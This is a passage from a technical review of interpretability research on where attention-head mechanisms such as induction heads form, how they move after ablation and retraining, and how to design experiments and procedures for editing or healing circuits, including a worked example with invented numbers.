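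He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of Pythia-160M on the indirect-object task. They replaced the outputs of small sets of heads with those from a prompt that had a different answer. They counted a set as sufficient to carry the answer if the model then preferred the other answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts. All ten models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate, but two models needed only one head, four models needed two heads and three models needed three heads. In the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

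The mechanism's location also changed within a single training run, without any ablation. From step 20,000 to the end of training, one model's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent, while the share of prompts on which its best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. A researcher who had switched off some other head at step 20,000 might easily have attributed this change to the ablation.

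Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) show in *What Survives the Reset* that earlier training can make the location of induction heads repeatable. They trained models with 144 heads on one body of text, replaced the embeddings, output matrix and tokenizer, and then trained the models on other English text. When the first stage had produced induction heads, the second stage kept them in nearly the same places. With an English first stage, three runs had induction heads in four positions in total, three of which were common to all the runs. Without a first stage, three runs with the same starting weights between the embeddings and the output had induction heads in twelve positions in total, none of which were common to all the runs.

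This seems to conflict with the HAPAX experiment, in which Şahin and colleagues found that the starting weights partly determined which heads learned to match tokens. But Fittschen and colleagues' models also differed in their embeddings, tokenizers and training data order. The heads' starting weights may give some of them an advantage that a different vocabulary removes.

Fittschen and colleagues then installed the circuit by copying two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the whole first layer from a trained model into an otherwise random one. After training on 30 million words, the new model had 79 per cent of the benefit of copying everything. Copying the first layer and six random heads gave 37 per cent, and copying the six circuit heads without the first layer gave 15 per cent. The researchers also wrote a circuit into the weights by hand. It did as well as the full copy,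 and the model kept using its induction heads during training.

The network used these installed mechanisms, unlike those in the toy model that arrive after the task is solved. The rest of the network couldn't yet do the job, so the installed heads had the advantage that an older path normally has. But the benefit didn't last. After 300 million words, a model given the full English first stage had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) only about 1 per cent lower than an untreated model's, because the untreated model had formed its own circuit. The researchers tested the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words.

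In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of 26 designs, with up to 50 training runs of each. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was almost 1 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. Similarity dipped more in the middle layers of deeper models. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaling, made deeper models more consistent across runs with almost no change in performance.

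The dip may partly reflect how distinctive the heads are. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers resemble their neighbours least, and a head that resembles its neighbours is easy to match in another run. The comparison also covers only where heads attend, not what they write, so a match doesn't establish that two heads have the same function. The residual stream was more consistent than the heads, which fits the argument that training constrains the sum of the heads' outputs more than each output individually.

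Studies that improve models by removing heads leave the question of location open. Nguyen and colleagues looked for up to three heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They ablated each head separately, kept the ten best candidates, and tried all 175 sets of one, two or three. Accuracy on new examples rose on each of four tasks in each of three models with about 3 billion parameters. The smallest gain was 1.3 percentage points, and the largest raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent.

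The search can miss heads that help only in combination, because it first tests each head individually. The study doesn't compare the selected heads with random sets or show whether another sample of examples would select the same heads. So a few heads can account for a gain in a particular model, but they may not be the same ones after retraining. Because these gains came without any training, the ablation itself may explain why a healed model does better than the original.

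### How the attention design affects the unit

The right unit for an ablation also depends on the design of the attention layers. In the standard design, each head has its own matrices for computing keys and values (the values are the vectors it copies). Many newer models use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be ablated, one after another, to remove 80 per cent of an ability in three Pythia models, which use the standard design, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

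| Ability | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object task | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Induction, in models that had it | 22 to 28 | 2 to 6 |
| Recall of facts | 50 to 135 | 1 |

The tests used facts that all models in the same family could recall. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, but the two families also differ in training data and methods, and their factual-recall prompts weren't the same.

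The comparison may also mix units of different sizes. Qwen2.5-1.5B has twelve heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts six heads, half of the layer's total. In the larger Qwen models, the most important component for the indirect-object task and for facts was in the first layer. Damage there could disrupt almost anything the model does, but the control for the indirect-object task was a head from a middle layer. A better control would remove the other set of keys and values in the first layer.

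*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model with a different design, multi-head latent attention, which compresses a layer's keys and values into one shared representation. All five induction heads it detected were in the same layer. The researchers suggest that sharing makes it more efficient to group the heads this way, but one model can't establish that. If they are right, the design would restrict where a replacement can form.

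### An experiment that would separate the views

None of this work shows whether training built a replacement for an ablated head. The models of Fittschen and colleagues would be well suited to testing this, because the researchers can choose where the first induction heads go. A training run of 100 million words also takes only about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so five kinds of run with three random seeds each would take about ten hours.

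The experiment would start from a model trained with the hand-built circuit long enough to depend on it. The researcher would first score all 144 heads on repeated random text, recording where each one attends, what it writes, and how much ablating it raises the loss. They would then mean-ablate the original induction heads together and score the others again. Heads whose effect on the loss grows are possible backups, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Repeating the ablation at several strengths would identify counterweights, as Ahmad and colleagues did.

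All the runs would continue from this checkpoint, with the same data in the same order within each seed:

| Run | Heads off | Heads with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | None |
| Main | Original induction heads | None |
| Hosts frozen | Original induction heads | Likely hosts |
| Others frozen | Original induction heads | Random heads from the hosts' layers |
| Random ablation | Random heads from the same layers as the originals | None |

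The researcher would use the measurements made before training to list the components likely to host the mechanism, and add any others that appear in the main run. The researcher should also exempt the original heads' weights from weight decay so they can be restored exactly. In every run, the researcher would save checkpoints often during the first few hundred steps and less often after that.

At each checkpoint, they would test the model with the original heads off and then with them on. The two main explanations predict different results:

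| Measurement | The replacement was already there | Training built it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss just after ablation | Rises little | Rises a lot, then falls over many steps |
| New host before training, with the original heads off | Already copies | Copies little or not at all |
| Recovery with likely hosts frozen | Nearly as good | Slower, less complete, or through other heads |
| Original heads switched back on | New host does less, and the logit returns to its old level | New host keeps copying, and the logit rises above its old level |

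The test in the last row is especially useful because a backup head responds to what the main heads write, while a head that learned to copy during training may keep copying regardless. But that head could also have learned to respond to the main heads' absence, so this test isn't enough on its own.

The argument that task loss ignores location is compatible with both columns. It predicts that the host will vary between seeds if several heads are equally suitable. Ordinary training should also not favour returning all the work to the original heads after they are restored. If all the work reliably returned to them in every seed while the new head could still copy well, something would be favouring the old location, which might be a difference in learning speed or a benefit to some other task.

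Those who think training can hold a mechanism in place would add runs that use gradient routing to let only one chosen head learn from repeated text. The mechanism should then form in that head in every seed. Continuing with ordinary training would show whether it stays there. The drift in the Pythia run makes it doubtful that it would, even if the loss remained flat.

Transferring the new host's weights would show how much of the new mechanism is in that head. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested a head in Pythia models by replacing its output, inserting its activations and moving its weights. To adapt this, the researcher would put the new host's trained weights into the model as it was before the ablation run, with the original heads still off. If the copying behavior recovers, the change is mostly in that head. If it doesn't, other components probably had to change too, much as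 the circuit heads in Fittschen and colleagues' work needed the first layer.

### A procedure for editing or healing a circuit

A researcher who only wants to edit a model can use a shorter version of this experiment.

1. **Define the behaviour.** Write inputs that need the mechanism and contrasting inputs that don't. Keep some of each for the final tests, and score them with the logit or log-probability of the right answer. In *Copying Before Suppression*, replacing one head's output with its mean cut the right name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose that name on 78 per cent of examples.
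2. **Find the whole set.** Ablate heads individually, then remove the main ones together and measure the rest again. Compare each set with many random sets from the same layers. If the random sets do similar damage, choose a different set or a different model before training anything.
3. **Make the training signal fit the aim.** To install a mechanism, add it before the model has another way to do the task, or weaken or penalise the old way. To remove one, stop rewarding the behaviour itself, because otherwise training can rebuild it elsewhere. To heal a model after deleting a head, ordinary task loss may be enough, provided that it doesn't matter which head takes over.
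4. **Train an untouched copy as well.** Give it the same data for the same number of steps, and save checkpoints of both models.
5. **Repeat the first tests.** Ablate the intended component, then its likely substitutes, then all of them together. An installed mechanism should have a large effect when ablated and should pass the contrasting inputs.
6. **Try to bring the old mechanism back.** Restore any head that was only switched off. If the aim was removal, also run a relearning test.

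In a relearning test, the researcher checks whether the edited model learns the old behaviour faster than a model that never had it, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists. For separate facts, it is safer to retrain on some and test on others, as Guo and colleagues did.

Fittschen and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing parts of a trained model with random weights and retraining it. The model kept 59 per cent of its original head start when they replaced the six circuit heads, but only 6 per cent when they also replaced the first layer. Deleting just the six heads would therefore leave much of what a model needs to relearn quickly, though the experiment measured general prediction and not copying alone.

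Claims about small differences also need a lot of prompts. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a certain set of heads carries the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. He and colleagues prove that the average number of trials must be at least

ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D is the information that each trial gives. If the true rate is μ and the threshold is τ, then

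D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, a true rate of 93 per cent requires at least 540 trials, and a true rate of 91 per cent requires about 5,200. He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims 38 per cent of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. For most edits, setting a threshold well away from the expected result is better than running thousands of extra prompts.

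### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to delete induction head H and retrain the model so that it can still copy. Early measurements suggest that two other heads, P and Q, could take over the copying. The invented numbers in the table show how much each head adds to the logit of the correct token on repeated text.

| Model | H | P | Q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, H on | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
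| Before training, H off | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.50 |
| After training with H off | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| The same trained model, H back on | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Untouched copy after training, H off for the test | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

P was a backup. It rose from 0.3 to 0.9 as soon as H was off, and training added only 0.2. Q contributed nothing before training, even with H off, so its contribution of 2.1 came from changes in the weights. But Q also gained 0.2 in the untouched copy, which the ablation can't have caused. The amount that P and Q gained because of the ablation is therefore

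(3.2 − 0.9) − (1.1 − 0.9) = 2.1

This is about two thirds of their final contribution of 3.2. Most of the remainder was there from the start.

The researcher then repeats the training with P and Q frozen, and the loss ends at 1.10, compared with 0.38 when two random heads from the same layers are frozen instead. Most of the recovery therefore needed changes in P or Q. In the trained model with H off, ablating P and Q together raises the loss to 2.80, while ablating any of 50 random pairs raises it no higher than 0.42. Ablating P and Q has almost no effect on texts with no repetition. Together, these results are good evidence that Q has acquired the copying mechanism, with some help from P.

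Switching H back on shows that the original mechanism is still intact. The three heads now add 5.5 to the logit, up from 3.3 at the start, so the model can copy in two places. The researcher should delete H's weights before releasing the model. The healing has worked, since the loss without H is 0.35, close to the original 0.30.

The same results would mean failure if the aim had been to stop the model from copying. The researcher might then delete P and Q as well and run a relearning test. If the model learned to copy again in 100 steps, while a comparison model that had never copied took 1,000, the deleted heads weren't the whole mechanism. The researcher would look next at the previous-token heads, because any new induction head could use the information they still supply. Deleting those too might harm other abilities, so it may be better to continue training with a loss that, like HAPAX's,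 doesn't reward copying.
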